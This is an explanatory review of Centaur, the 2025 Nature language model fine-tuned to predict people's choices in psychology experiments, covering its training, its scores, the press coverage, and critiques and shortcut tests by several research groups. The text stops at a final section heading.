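# The Reception and Critiques of Centaur, the 2025 Nature Model of Human Behavior

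## What the Centaur paper claimed and how it was first reported

Centaur is a language model that predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, cognitive scientists at the German research center Helmholtz Munich, led the team that built it. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the recorded choices of about 60,000 people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented the result in Nature on July 2, 2025.

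Psychology has many small mathematical models, each for one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people weigh gambles but not how they learn or plan. In 1990 Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, called for a unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms that explains behavior across many mental abilities. Binz and Schulz's team offered Centaur as a step toward such a theory. Cognitive scientists have disagreed about that claim since the day the paper came out.

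### Training on transcripts

The team assembled its own training data, called Psych-101. It holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, mainly on learning and decision-making. The researchers looked for experiments with public trial-by-trial data that they could put into words without losing much information, and they wrote each one out by hand in plain English.

Each transcript covers one person's whole session. A sample from Binz and colleagues opens with instructions explaining that there are two slot machines, B and C, that each choice wins or loses points, and that the goal is to win as many points as possible. The transcript then records the session line by line. The participant presses C and loses 8 points, presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and gets 1 point. Double angle brackets enclose every key the person pressed. Other tasks use the same format,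 including gambles, remembering streams of letters, and picking the odd one out of three objects.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. The team counted the error only on the tokens inside the brackets, so Centaur learned to predict people's responses and not the wording of the instructions. Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens, roughly 24 for each choice, and most of that text serves only as context. The context includes the participant's earlier choices, called the choice history, and much of the later criticism concerns how far Centaur's success depends on it.

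Llama's own parameters stayed as they were. The team added low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices that sit beside the large ones in the network. Where a layer of Llama turns its input $X$ into $XW$, the same layer in Centaur computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$, and $\alpha$ scales their contribution. $L_1$ has 8 columns and $L_2$ has 8 rows. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, $W$ would hold 64 million numbers, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ together would hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters make up 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or about 100 million. Training took about five days on one A100 graphics processor and made a single pass over the data. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns patterns specific to its training data that do not carry over to new data.

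### How well it predicted

For the main test the team held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and measured prediction error on them by negative log-likelihood. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the choice a person actually made on trial $i$, its score over $n$ choices is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave two options equal probability would score 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A choice to which the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30.

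Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and the domain-specific cognitive models, which are small models built for one kind of task, 0.56. These averages imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. With nearly a million held-out responses, chance cannot explain the gap, but it is only seven or eight percentage points, and the effect sizes the team reports (0.20 against Llama, 0.18 against the cognitive models) are small by the usual convention. The improvement seems to come from the human data in particular, because three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for other purposes predicted people no better than plain Llama.

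Binz and colleagues write that Centaur beat the cognitive models "in all but one experiment". Critics have since repeated this as 159 out of 160, but the correct figure is 31 out of 32 kinds of task. The team's 14 cognitive and statistical models covered most of the tasks but not all, and the comparison leaves out any experiment without one. The chart in Nature shows 32 kinds of task, some of them merging several studies. The full table of results in *Centaur*, the 2024 preprint by Binz, Akata and colleagues, has 40 rows. So eight kinds of task, including word recall, risky choice and aversive learning, had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur.

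The models Centaur was compared with also varied in quality. Centaur lost only on a grammar judgment task, by 1.44 to 1.41, to a lookup table that stores how likely people are to give each answer on each trial and is not a theory of grammar. In six other tasks, including two tests of short-term memory, the "cognitive model" starts from the correct answer and estimates only how often people give it. Every cognitive model also had to use one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the transcript. That is a reasonable way to test predictions about new people, but elsewhere in the same paper the team fitted such models with separate parameters for each participant.

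Some of the scores should also be checked. Centaur's error is 0.0000 on the go/no-go task, where people press a key for one color and hold back for another. In the sample transcript, the brackets enclose only the presses, and the key is always X. If this holds throughout the data, a model can predict every bracketed response by learning that it is always X, whether or not it has learned anything about impulse control.

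One analysis in the Nature paper is directly relevant to the role of choice history. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response without the rest of the session. Centaur then no longer outperformed the cognitive models and only matched them.

### Tests on new experiments

The paper claims that Centaur is a general model of behavior, so it should predict what people do in experiments that were not in its training data, as well as what new people do in familiar ones. Unfamiliar experiments are harder to predict, and the team tested Centaur on three kinds of them.

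The mildest test changed only the cover story. In the two-step task, a participant chooses a vehicle, which leads to one of two places, and then makes a second choice there in the hope of a reward. Psych-101 has versions in which spaceships fly to planets, and the test used magic carpets instead. The next test changed the structure of the task. It used Maggie's farm, a three-armed bandit, in which participants choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain payoffs. Psych-101 has such games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The last test used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. The team had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

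| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-carpet story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) | 0.69 (50%) |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) | 1.10 (33%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none | about 2.0 (13%) |

*Negative log-likelihood, with the matching typical probability in brackets. The guessing score for logical reasoning follows from the preprint, which scored the same test relative to chance.*

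Centaur came first in all three tests, but the results are not equally strong. The magic-carpet result is solid but modest. In the three-armed bandit, the cognitive model did barely better than guessing because the team had fitted its parameters to a two-option game and reused them unchanged. Llama is the better comparison there, and Centaur still clearly beat it. The logical reasoning result is weak. Fine-tuning helped, but Centaur typically assigned a probability of 19% to the person's actual answer, compared with 13% for random guessing.

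The team also tested Centaur on six more experiments from outside the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's in all but one, a long sequential decision task where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur behaved much like people in a few tasks when they fed its own choices back into it, and that fine-tuning made its internal activity a somewhat better predictor of brain scans.

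### From preprint to Nature

The first version of the paper made stronger claims than the published one. In the preprint of October 2024, Binz and colleagues called Centaur "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition" and expected it to have "a disruptive impact on the cognitive sciences". In a table in the main text, they checked the model against twelve criteria for a unified theory, which go back to Newell. They marked nine as met, left self-awareness open, and conceded that Centaur did not explain how abilities develop in childhood or arose through evolution. Some of these judgments were lenient. They counted Centaur as able to "operate in real time" although a simulated session of the two-step task took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 for a person.

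Neither phrase remained in the Nature version, whose abstract concludes that it is possible to discover models "that capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains". The team moved the Newell criteria to the supplement and replaced them with a case study in which they used Centaur to improve a small, readable model of how people choose between products. They also changed how they measured performance. The preprint had used a pseudo-R², which sets guessing at 0 and perfect prediction at 1. Centaur scored 0.50 on it, Llama 0.36 and the cognitive models 0.32.

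In the Nature paper, Binz and colleagues still call Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition" and claim that it can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment expressible in natural language. They also kept a passage about the cognitive decathlon, an older proposal to judge rival models by their total performance over ten experiments. They write that Centaur went through the equivalent of sixteen decathlons and "consistently won every competition". The figure of sixteen presumably comes from dividing 160 experiments by ten. That would include experiments with no established model to compare with Centaur, and one experiment that Centaur lost. But both versions end by describing a unified theory as the next step, so even the preprint did not call Centaur a theory.

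Critics do not always distinguish the Nature paper from its earlier version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique that appeared nine months after the Nature paper, still says the team presents Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory. The team made a similar claim in the earlier version but removed it before publication.

### The coverage of July 2025

The boldest wording came from the researchers' own institute. Helmholtz Munich headlined its press release *AI That Thinks Like Us*, although the Nature paper reports data about choices. In the release, Binz says the tool can predict behavior "in any situation described in natural language". The paper says any *experiment*, and in the supplement to the preprint the team had left real-world applications to future research. Helmholtz Munich also listed moral dilemmas among the contents of Psych-101, but moral decision-making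 was one of the tests the team had kept out of it.

According to the release, Centaur predicts reaction times "with surprising precision". In that analysis, the team measured how uncertain the model's prediction was before each choice and used this in a regression on how long people took. Centaur did not produce any reaction times itself. The regression accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% when the team used plain Llama.

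Other headlines stayed closer to the evidence. The German technology site heise online's *Study* said only that the model "predicts human behavior". In Science, O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, attributed a stronger claim to the researchers and gave the skeptics equal prominence. "Simulates the human mind" is still stronger than anything in the Nature abstract, which refers to simulating behavior. In 2026, Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave Centaur's accuracy as "up to 64%" across a series of experiments, but the paper reports that figure for a single game about predicting other people's moves.

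The New York Times (2025) ran the longest of these accounts on the day of publication. It described a system that can "behave as if it has a human mind" and reported that Centaur gave humanlike answers to the logic questions, but did not mention that its predictions had been close to guessing. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, called the model "pretty impressive" and the first to do all these types of task the way a human subject does. The article introduces Poldrack as someone with no part in the study, which is true of the research, but Nature's acknowledgments list him among the paper's peer reviewers. Ilia Sucholutsky, a computer scientist at New York University, was struck by how much Centaur outperformed classical cognitive models.

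The New York Times also quoted two cognitive scientists, Olivia Guest and Gary Lupyan, who objected that prediction is not the goal of their field. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind. The University of Bristol published harsher criticism under the headline *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Katherine Storrs, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Auckland, took a position between the enthusiasts and the skeptics. She told Science that the paper makes some unjustified sweeping claims, but that a lot of time and effort had gone into the dataset and the model, and that the work "may end up paying off scientifically in the long run". She said many in her field were "cautiously excited" about tools of this kind. The neuroscientist Blake Richards thought it might be useful to study what goes on inside Centaur.

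## The objection that predicting behavior does not explain the mind

Most of the cognitive scientists who criticized Centaur accepted that it predicts choices well but doubted that its predictions could show how people make those choices. "The goal is not prediction," Gary Lupyan told The New York Times. "The goal is understanding." Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring", because Binz and Schulz's team had not used a theory of cognition to build the model. In MIT Technology Review she compared Centaur to a calculator, which can predict the answer a person good at arithmetic will give to a sum, though nobody would learn how people add by studying one.

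The comparison is a little unfair. A calculator matches people's answers only when they get the sum right, while Centaur also predicts choices that have no right answer, such as which gamble someone will take, so it must have learned something about human habits. But as Guest argues, whatever it learned is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as a theory.

Two papers develop this objection in detail. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports independent tests of the model. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) examines what a theory of cognition has to contain.

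### Lists of 256 digits and one-millisecond responses

Jeffrey Bowers, the University of Bristol psychologist who called Centaur "absurd", thinks Psych-101 is a valuable resource. But his group objects that nobody had put the model through a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that could have exposed a claim as false if it were false. In a comment on Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Bowers wrote that Binz's team had only checked how well Centaur predicted withheld data in the 160 experiments, and had not changed a variable to see whether the model reacted as people do.

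The objection is fair to the main comparison but not to the whole paper. In one additional experiment, people watched two players in a game like rock, paper, scissors and learned to predict their moves. People had trouble predicting moves generated by an equation, and so did Centaur. Centaur could have failed this test, because a model that simply picked up regularities might well have predicted those moves more easily.

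Bowers's group tested Centaur on digit span, a short-term memory task in which a person repeats a list of digits in order. Most people manage about seven. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted performance in this task better than the competing model. Bowers's group varied the length of the list. Six days before the Nature paper appeared, Bowers (2025) wrote on social media that Centaur showed no humanlike limit and "sometimes" repeated 256 digits perfectly. In his comment to Mayo, he said "often" instead of "sometimes".

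Centaur can repeat 256 digits because it receives the list as text and can look back at every digit while it answers, so it only has to copy. A person with the list printed in front of them could do the same. For this reason *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of people with 54 language models, does not treat the models' digit spans as estimates of memory capacity. Its results also show that the models are not limited by a human memory span. They repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three-digit lists correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

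Still, Bowers's test counts against Centaur even if it does not measure memory. Binz and colleagues' claim covers any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, and digit span with a long list is one. Everyone knows roughly how people would do, and Centaur gets it wrong. Its training data presumably contained no list nearly that long, so the result shows that Centaur does not reproduce a basic human limit in conditions outside its training data.

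The reaction-time test is much weaker. It used the serial reaction time task, in which people press keys as quickly as they can in response to a series of signals. Bowers reports that Centaur predicted people's reaction times badly. It also gave accurate responses in 1 millisecond, or in any other time the group requested.

But the response times Centaur gives are generated text, not measurements. A go/no-go transcript in Psych-101, for example, records that a participant pressed X "in 381.0ms". The time is outside the brackets that mark what Centaur learned to predict, so training on that task never penalized it for writing an impossible one. Orr and colleagues, who are no less critical of Centaur than Bowers is, also say that its response times shouldn't be taken literally. Asking for 1 millisecond mainly shows that a language model will write a number when asked. That is a poor test of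 a model trained on choices, although it is a good reason not to use Centaur to simulate experiments about speed.

Bowers submitted the work to Nature, whose editor declined it. According to the passage Bowers quotes, Binz's team had acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory, and nobody should expect it to match people in "extreme situations". The journal eLife objected that the criticism depended on one result, which different training might change. Bowers answered that it is not extreme to expect a model of short-term memory to have a limit on short-term memory, and that the model Nature published has none. Bowers has the stronger argument. Although a list of 256 digits is extreme, most people would already fail to recall a list of 15, which is not.

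### Two clocks that agree

Bowers also makes an argument that would apply even if Centaur matched people on every test, including the long lists, where it does not. He told Science that Centaur can give humanlike answers by means nothing like those of a human mind, just as a digital clock and an analog clock can show the same time although they work in completely different ways.

Mayo describes an earlier vision experiment by Bowers's group that shows how this can happen. People and image-recognition networks learned to sort objects into categories from labeled examples. Nobody told them that the arrangement of an object's parts determined its category. Both appeared to do well. The experimenters then rearranged the same parts, so that a part that had been above another was now below it. People changed their answers, but the networks did not, because they had learned to recognize the parts.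 More examples of the original kind would not have revealed the difference.

Yet behavior did reveal it, once the experimenters found the right change to make, so matching outputs can be evidence about mechanism. Psychologists cannot watch a memory being retrieved, and much of what they know about the process comes from the pattern of people's errors. If two clocks not only agreed at noon but also slowed down together in the cold, we would start to suspect that they had similar works. Centaur's agreement with people is likewise stronger evidence if it holds under many different conditions. Federico Adolfi, a computational cognitive scientist at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, told Science that stringent tests would probably show the model to be "very easy to break", and that 160 experiments are "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition".

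### What a theory has to rule out

Orr and colleagues come from the tradition that Newell started. Several of them work on cognitive architectures, which are computer programs that apply one fixed set of mental mechanisms to many tasks. The best known are Soar, which Newell helped create, and ACT-R. The group agrees with Binz's team that psychology needs to bring its separate models together, but argues that Centaur leads toward a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition".

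Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur, as it stands, offers no path to a unified theory, because theories in this field consist of mechanisms. In ACT-R, for example, a memory becomes harder to retrieve as time passes and easier with use, which is why the program forgets. Centaur includes no such proposed mechanism. The conclusion is partly true by definition, since a model without specified mechanisms is not a theory if theories must specify them. Binz's team does not say that Centaur is a theory.

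Their stronger argument is that a theory of the mind should rule out some behavior. Every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones or recalling events more easily as the years go by, and every serious theory of learning rules out unrewarded actions becoming more frequent. If people behaved in these ways, the theories would be wrong. Centaur, in contrast, could probably learn any of these patterns if they were in its training data. And if its predictions had been no better than chance, nobody could say which idea about the mind had failed, because the problem might have been the data, the fine-tuning or any of the 70 billion parameters. This is why the paper's title uses the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to be "even wrong".

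This criticism applies better to the method than to the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and Bowers showed that one of them is wrong. Orr and colleagues can fairly say that psychologists learn nothing about people from the error, because no assumption about memory went into the model. But they offer no experiment to show that Centaur would learn inhuman behavior as easily as human behavior. Someone could test this by fine-tuning Llama on invented data in which long lists are easier to remember than short ones. Cognitive architectures are also less strict than the examples suggest, since researchers usually write new rules and adjust parameters for each task.

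Orr and colleagues rightly point out that the Nature paper did not compare Centaur with any model from a cognitive architecture, although these architectures are the existing candidates for a unified theory. The paper therefore cannot show whether Centaur predicts human behavior better than they do.

In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, the same group (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) disputes that Centaur is general at all. They imagine a demon that compares experiments by their instructions, their goals and the procedure the participant follows. Centaur's procedure is always to read some text and produce the next token, so the demon finds no difference within any of the 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments. On this view, Centaur completes a story about someone who took part in an experiment, rather than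 taking part itself.

The description is accurate, but the conclusion depends on the level of detail. Described coarsely enough, a brain also does just one thing, passing signals between cells. Centaur might handle gambles and word lists through quite different steps inside the network, and the demon's definition rules out that possibility without anyone having checked. Dirk Wulff, a co-author of the Centaur paper, had already objected to this style of argument about language models in general. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that people who dismiss these models as "just next-token predictors" need a better justification.

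The story comparison suggests that it would be useful to test people on the text versions of the experiments. Orr and colleagues note that Binz's team has not done this. Centaur reads transcripts, but the original participants saw colors, heard instructions and pressed keys under time pressure. If people behaved differently when they only read about the task, Centaur would be predicting behavior in one experiment from a description that amounts to a different one.

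### Newell's criteria

Binz's team marked nine of Newell's twelve criteria as met. In their own table, Orr and colleagues give the finished model a yes on only three: using language, using a vast amount of knowledge, and coping with the unexpected. On the last, they add that there is no evidence independent of Centaur's training, but they overlook the experiments Binz's team kept out of the training data.

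Their case is stronger on three criteria that they reject or leave open. One is that a theory should operate in real time. Newell wanted a theory to specify how long mental steps take. Centaur's running time depends on the computer, and the model does not specify, for instance, how long a person needs to hold back a response.

Another is learning from the environment. Centaur's parameters stopped changing when training ended, and Orr and colleagues accuse Binz's team of confusing the model with the process that produced it. The criticism is mostly right. Centaur does adjust its predictions as wins and losses accumulate in a transcript, which is a kind of learning, but nothing carries over to the next session.

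The last is that the model should be realizable in the brain. Here Binz's team relied on the finding that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans slightly better than Llama's does. Orr and colleagues reply that the team had to fit a separate regression for each person and each brain region, so success shows only that the model and the brain both contain information about the task. The second of the two scan analyses supports their caution. It used scans of five people reading short sentences, and the benefit of fine-tuning barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and was not significant in any single layer of the network.

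### How Centaur's authors have answered

Binz's team does not appear to have published a formal reply to Bowers or Orr. But Nature's editor called the rejected submission an "exchange", which suggests that the team had written a response to go with it.

The Nature paper anticipated hostility. Its conclusion recalls an old worry that psychologists would treat a unified model as an "intruder with improper pheromones", leading to an "attack of the killer bees" in which researchers defend their established approaches. The cognitive decathlon was supposed to prevent this by letting models compete on results. This is a weak answer to the critics, because a contest scored on prediction cannot settle whether prediction is the right goal. Orr and colleagues are also hardly defending small, separate models against unification, since they have worked toward unified theories themselves.

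Asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, Binz conceded to The New York Times that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hoped that it could serve as a benchmark for theories. If a theory of how people gamble predicts their choices less well than Centaur does, the theory is missing a predictable part of their behavior. Binz agrees with Lupyan about the goal. "Our ultimate goal here at the institute is to understand human cognition," he told BBC Science Focus in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*.

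### The case study on choosing products

The Nature paper gives one worked example of how a model that is not itself an explanation might help to produce one. It uses an older experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good (1) or not (0). The original study considered three strategies. People might add up the ratings, giving better experts more weight, or just count the good ratings, or follow the best expert who preferred one product to the other.

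Binz and colleagues first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning, and asked it to explain what the participants were doing. They picked out one of its suggestions. People count the good ratings, it proposed, and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. The team wrote this rule as a small mathematical model and compared it with the others by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

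$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the model gives to all the choices people made, and $k$ is the number of parameters fitted to the data. Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter costs two points. The new rule beat all three older strategies with a score of 181.7, but Centaur scored 72.5. (Centaur's score cannot include its own parameters, because the adapters alone would add about 200 million points.)

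A gap between Centaur's predictions and a simple model's is useful because people are inconsistent. When the simple model misses a choice, the choice may have been random. If Centaur predicted it, there was probably a pattern to explain. Researchers call this method scientific regret minimization. It normally requires a large new dataset to train the predictive model, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

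The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new rule did not. In all of them, people had sided with a better expert even though the other product had more good ratings. In one, the experts, from best to worst, rated product A 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B 0, 1, 1, 1. B has more good ratings, and since there is no tie, the rule picks B. The participant picked A, which the best expert had preferred.

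Binz and colleagues concluded that people do not switch so strictly from one strategy to the other. They replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read and understand it. The team also estimated an 83% probability that it described more participants than any other model in the comparison.

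This answers the objection that Centaur is useless for theory. Centaur helped researchers find a pattern, and the result is a claim about human decision-making that further experiments could refute. But this is compatible with everything Guest and Lupyan said, because the explanation is in the small model. DeepSeek-R1 generated the first version of that model, and the researchers worked out the correction, using Centaur only to find where to look.

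The example is also limited. The experiment seems to be part of Psych-101, so Centaur was probably trained on data from most of its participants, and it may be a worse guide to tasks outside its training data. The team found the pattern and scored the revised model on the same data, without testing it on new people. Bowers's point about clocks also applies to small models. Even this one leaves some doubt about mechanism, because someone who adds up the ratings but gives the best expert a lot of extra weight would make many of the same choices.

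Two later projects took the idea further. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model make the corrections that the researchers had made by hand. The resulting models predicted people's choices about as well as the randomness in those choices allows, though again in a task of the same type. *AUTOCOG*, the system described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), also studies choices based on expert ratings, but it designs new experiments and runs them on people recruited online. It then uses the new data to select among theories, which is a more severe test than checking whether they agree with Centaur.

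Binz's plans partly address the critics' objection. *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, his proposal for a 2026 European Research Council grant, describes Centaur as a black box, "useful for many applications, but not explanatory in itself". He wants to build language models with humanlike memory, learning rules and planning, and to check whether they reproduce known psychological effects when they generate behavior themselves. Orr and colleagues asked for mechanisms of this kind. A model with humanlike memory, for example, should not be able to repeat 256 digits.

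## Tests of whether Centaur uses the task or only past choices

Suppose someone playing two slot machines presses the same key as last time on 90% of trials. A rule that always gives a repeat a probability of 90%, and uses nothing else, has a prediction error (negative log-likelihood) of

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

Guessing scores 0.69, so the rule halves the error without using the payoffs, the instructions or the fact that the keys work slot machines.

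Centaur receives every earlier choice a participant made, so it could have learned many rules like this one. Shortcut learning is when a model predicts well from a surface regularity instead of from what the task is about. If that is how Centaur beat the cognitive models, its success has little to do with how people gamble, plan or learn. Three pairs of researchers have tested this by deleting parts of the transcripts and measuring how much worse Centaur's predictions become.

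### Deleting the task or the history

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur with four experiments. In some they deleted the task and kept the choices. In others they kept the task and deleted the choice history, so Centaur had to predict each choice separately. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when it had only the choices, but fell behind them when it had only the task. They concluded that "much of its advantage" comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

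To delete the task, researchers removed the goal and every payoff from a slot-machine game with 30 options, where neighboring options pay similar amounts. In a judgment task where people estimate a value from several cues, they removed the cues, which left little more than a string of numbers.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran Centaur on similar versions of both tasks. Given only past choices, Centaur scored slightly better than the cognitive model in the game (2.62 against 2.76, where lower is better) and about the same in the judgment task (1.94 against 1.92). Given the full transcript, it scored 1.82 and 1.14. Past choices alone therefore gave Centaur about 15% of its lead in the game and none of it in the judgment task. Xie and Zhu left slightly more text in their version of the game, which may have helped Centaur a little, but "much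 of its advantage" still looks too strong.

The opposite test, which keeps the task but removes the history, is harder to interpret. One of the experiments was the product-choice task from the Nature case study, in which some people count the experts' good ratings and others follow the best expert. A participant's earlier answers show which strategy they use only when combined with the ratings. Oh and Gobet found that Centaur scores 0.06 with the full transcript but 0.74, worse than guessing, with choices alone. Deleting the history therefore removes information about the participant, so a worse score afterwards does not show that Centaur was ignoring the task. The same caution applies to the two experiments in which Centaur lost its lead when Binz and colleagues removed the rest of the session.

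### An order always to press J

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University altered the transcripts of four tasks in three ways. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the line-by-line record of the session. In another, they kept only the bracketed keys. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, whatever came before or after.

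Given only the keys, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. In the other two versions, it beat them on all four tasks and beat plain Llama on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur "does not truly understand instructions" and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also report that it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, and acknowledge that it "remains sensitive to contextual information".

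They describe the four tasks as the ones where Centaur best captures human behavior, but these are the tasks where it had its largest leads over the cognitive models. A large lead can also mean that the cognitive model is poor, and Oh and Gobet's scores show how much this matters.

| Task | Full text | No instructions | Choices only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines, 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
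| Judgment from cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Gardening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

*Negative log-likelihood in Oh and Gobet's rerun of Centaur; lower is better. Their choices-only version also keeps a line naming the possible answers, so it differs slightly from Liu and Ding's.*

In the gardening task, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Given only past choices, Centaur does no better there than guessing. It still easily beats the cognitive model, because that model does worse than guessing. Guessing is therefore the better standard for this test, and by that standard past choices are of some use only in the other three tasks.

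Scoring above chance without the task does not show that Centaur misunderstands it. Liu and Ding expected a model with real understanding to fall to chance once they removed the task, but anyone shown ten Js in a row would bet on another J, even if they understood the game perfectly.

The version without instructions also leaves a lot of the task in place. One line of the gardening transcript describes a fairly leafy tree with few branches in the North garden, the participant's choice to reject it by pressing J, and the 50 points that planting it would have earned. After a few lines like this, most readers could work out the rules.

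The order to press J tests whether Centaur follows instructions, which Binz's team didn't train it to do. They started from a version of Llama without instruction training, then trained it only to predict which keys people pressed. In the altered transcripts, the order comes before the record of a participant who never received it and kept pressing other keys too. The sensible prediction is that this participant will continue as before, so Centaur would have been a worse model of them if it had answered J every time. A fairer test would give people and Centaur the same new instruction, such as to lose as many points as possible, and check whether both change their behavior.

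### The same question in 27 experiments

Oh and Gobet also ran a much larger test. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them, along with Centaur itself, on altered transcripts from 27 experiments. They first deleted the instructions. Next they replaced what participants saw and won with placeholders, so that "85 points" became "some points" and the transcript kept its shape. Finally they deleted everything except the choices and a line naming the possible answers. They measured how much of a model's predictive success survived:

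$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, $k$ is the number of options and $\ln k$ is the NLL for guessing. $R$ is 1 if the deletion leaves the NLL unchanged and 0 if the model then does no better than guessing.

The eight models averaged 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with placeholders and −0.26 with choices alone. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend mainly on what participants saw and were told, and that choice history alone is not enough.

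They are right that choice history isn't enough, but the average makes it look less useful than it is. Centaur's own scores, which they list by task, also average about −0.26. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from one experiment on learning from rewards, where Centaur made confident wrong predictions from the choices alone and scored 2.01, worse than the 0.69 for guessing. Without that experiment, the average is about zero, and the median of all 27 experiments is about 0.25. In the Iowa gambling task, where people draw cards from four decks, Centaur keeps almost 90% of its success with choices alone.

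Past choices therefore improve predictions a great deal in some tasks and not at all in others. Even where they help a lot, using them is not always a shortcut, because people drift toward options that have given high rewards, and so their choices carry information about those rewards. The deletions also produce transcripts unlike anything in the training data, which may worsen a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Training a model on choices alone from the start would give a cleaner measure of how much information they contain.

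Another of Oh and Gobet's tests avoids this problem by shuffling the earlier trials without deleting any. In the odd-one-out task, each set of three objects is unrelated to the previous set, so the order should not matter. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed. Shuffling would have changed the predictions of a model that relied on the most recent choices, so this is good evidence against the repetition rule, at least in that task. In a second task, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the last answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this task, as it should, but it would also have changed those of a model that used shortcuts.

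### New people and new experiments

Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur's high scores may come from overfitting. The main test in Nature rules out the simplest form, memorizing the test choices themselves, because Centaur never saw the held-out participants' choices. In experiments where everyone got the same questions, it could still have memorized the most common answers. It could also have learned habits that new participants share, such as repeating earlier choices.

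Ding made this point to Live Science with the example of a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. If the next exam has the same quirks, the tricks still work and nobody notices that the student is guessing.

Some of the tests on new experiments are more informative than others. People may still tend to repeat their choices when magic carpets replace spaceships or a third slot machine is added, so Centaur could still predict many choices from earlier ones. Its success there mainly shows that it doesn't depend on a familiar story or a fixed number of options. The logical reasoning questions are a better test because one answer reveals little about the next, and Centaur did only slightly better than guessing on them.

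Oh and Gobet tested Centaur on 18 more experiments from Psych-201, a larger dataset that Binz's team has since built. On the 15 where they could calculate a guessing score, Centaur closed 46% of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction, compared with 37% for the best model without fine-tuning. That model had only 14 billion parameters, so some of Centaur's advantage may come from its size, but what Centaur learned seems to carry over to these experiments to some extent.

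Model size mattered much less on the main test in Nature, which used new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, could match Oh and Gobet's rerun of Centaur, though the rerun had scored slightly worse than the published version. The test is therefore easier than it looks. On new experiments, the larger models were clearly better.

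### Counting parameters

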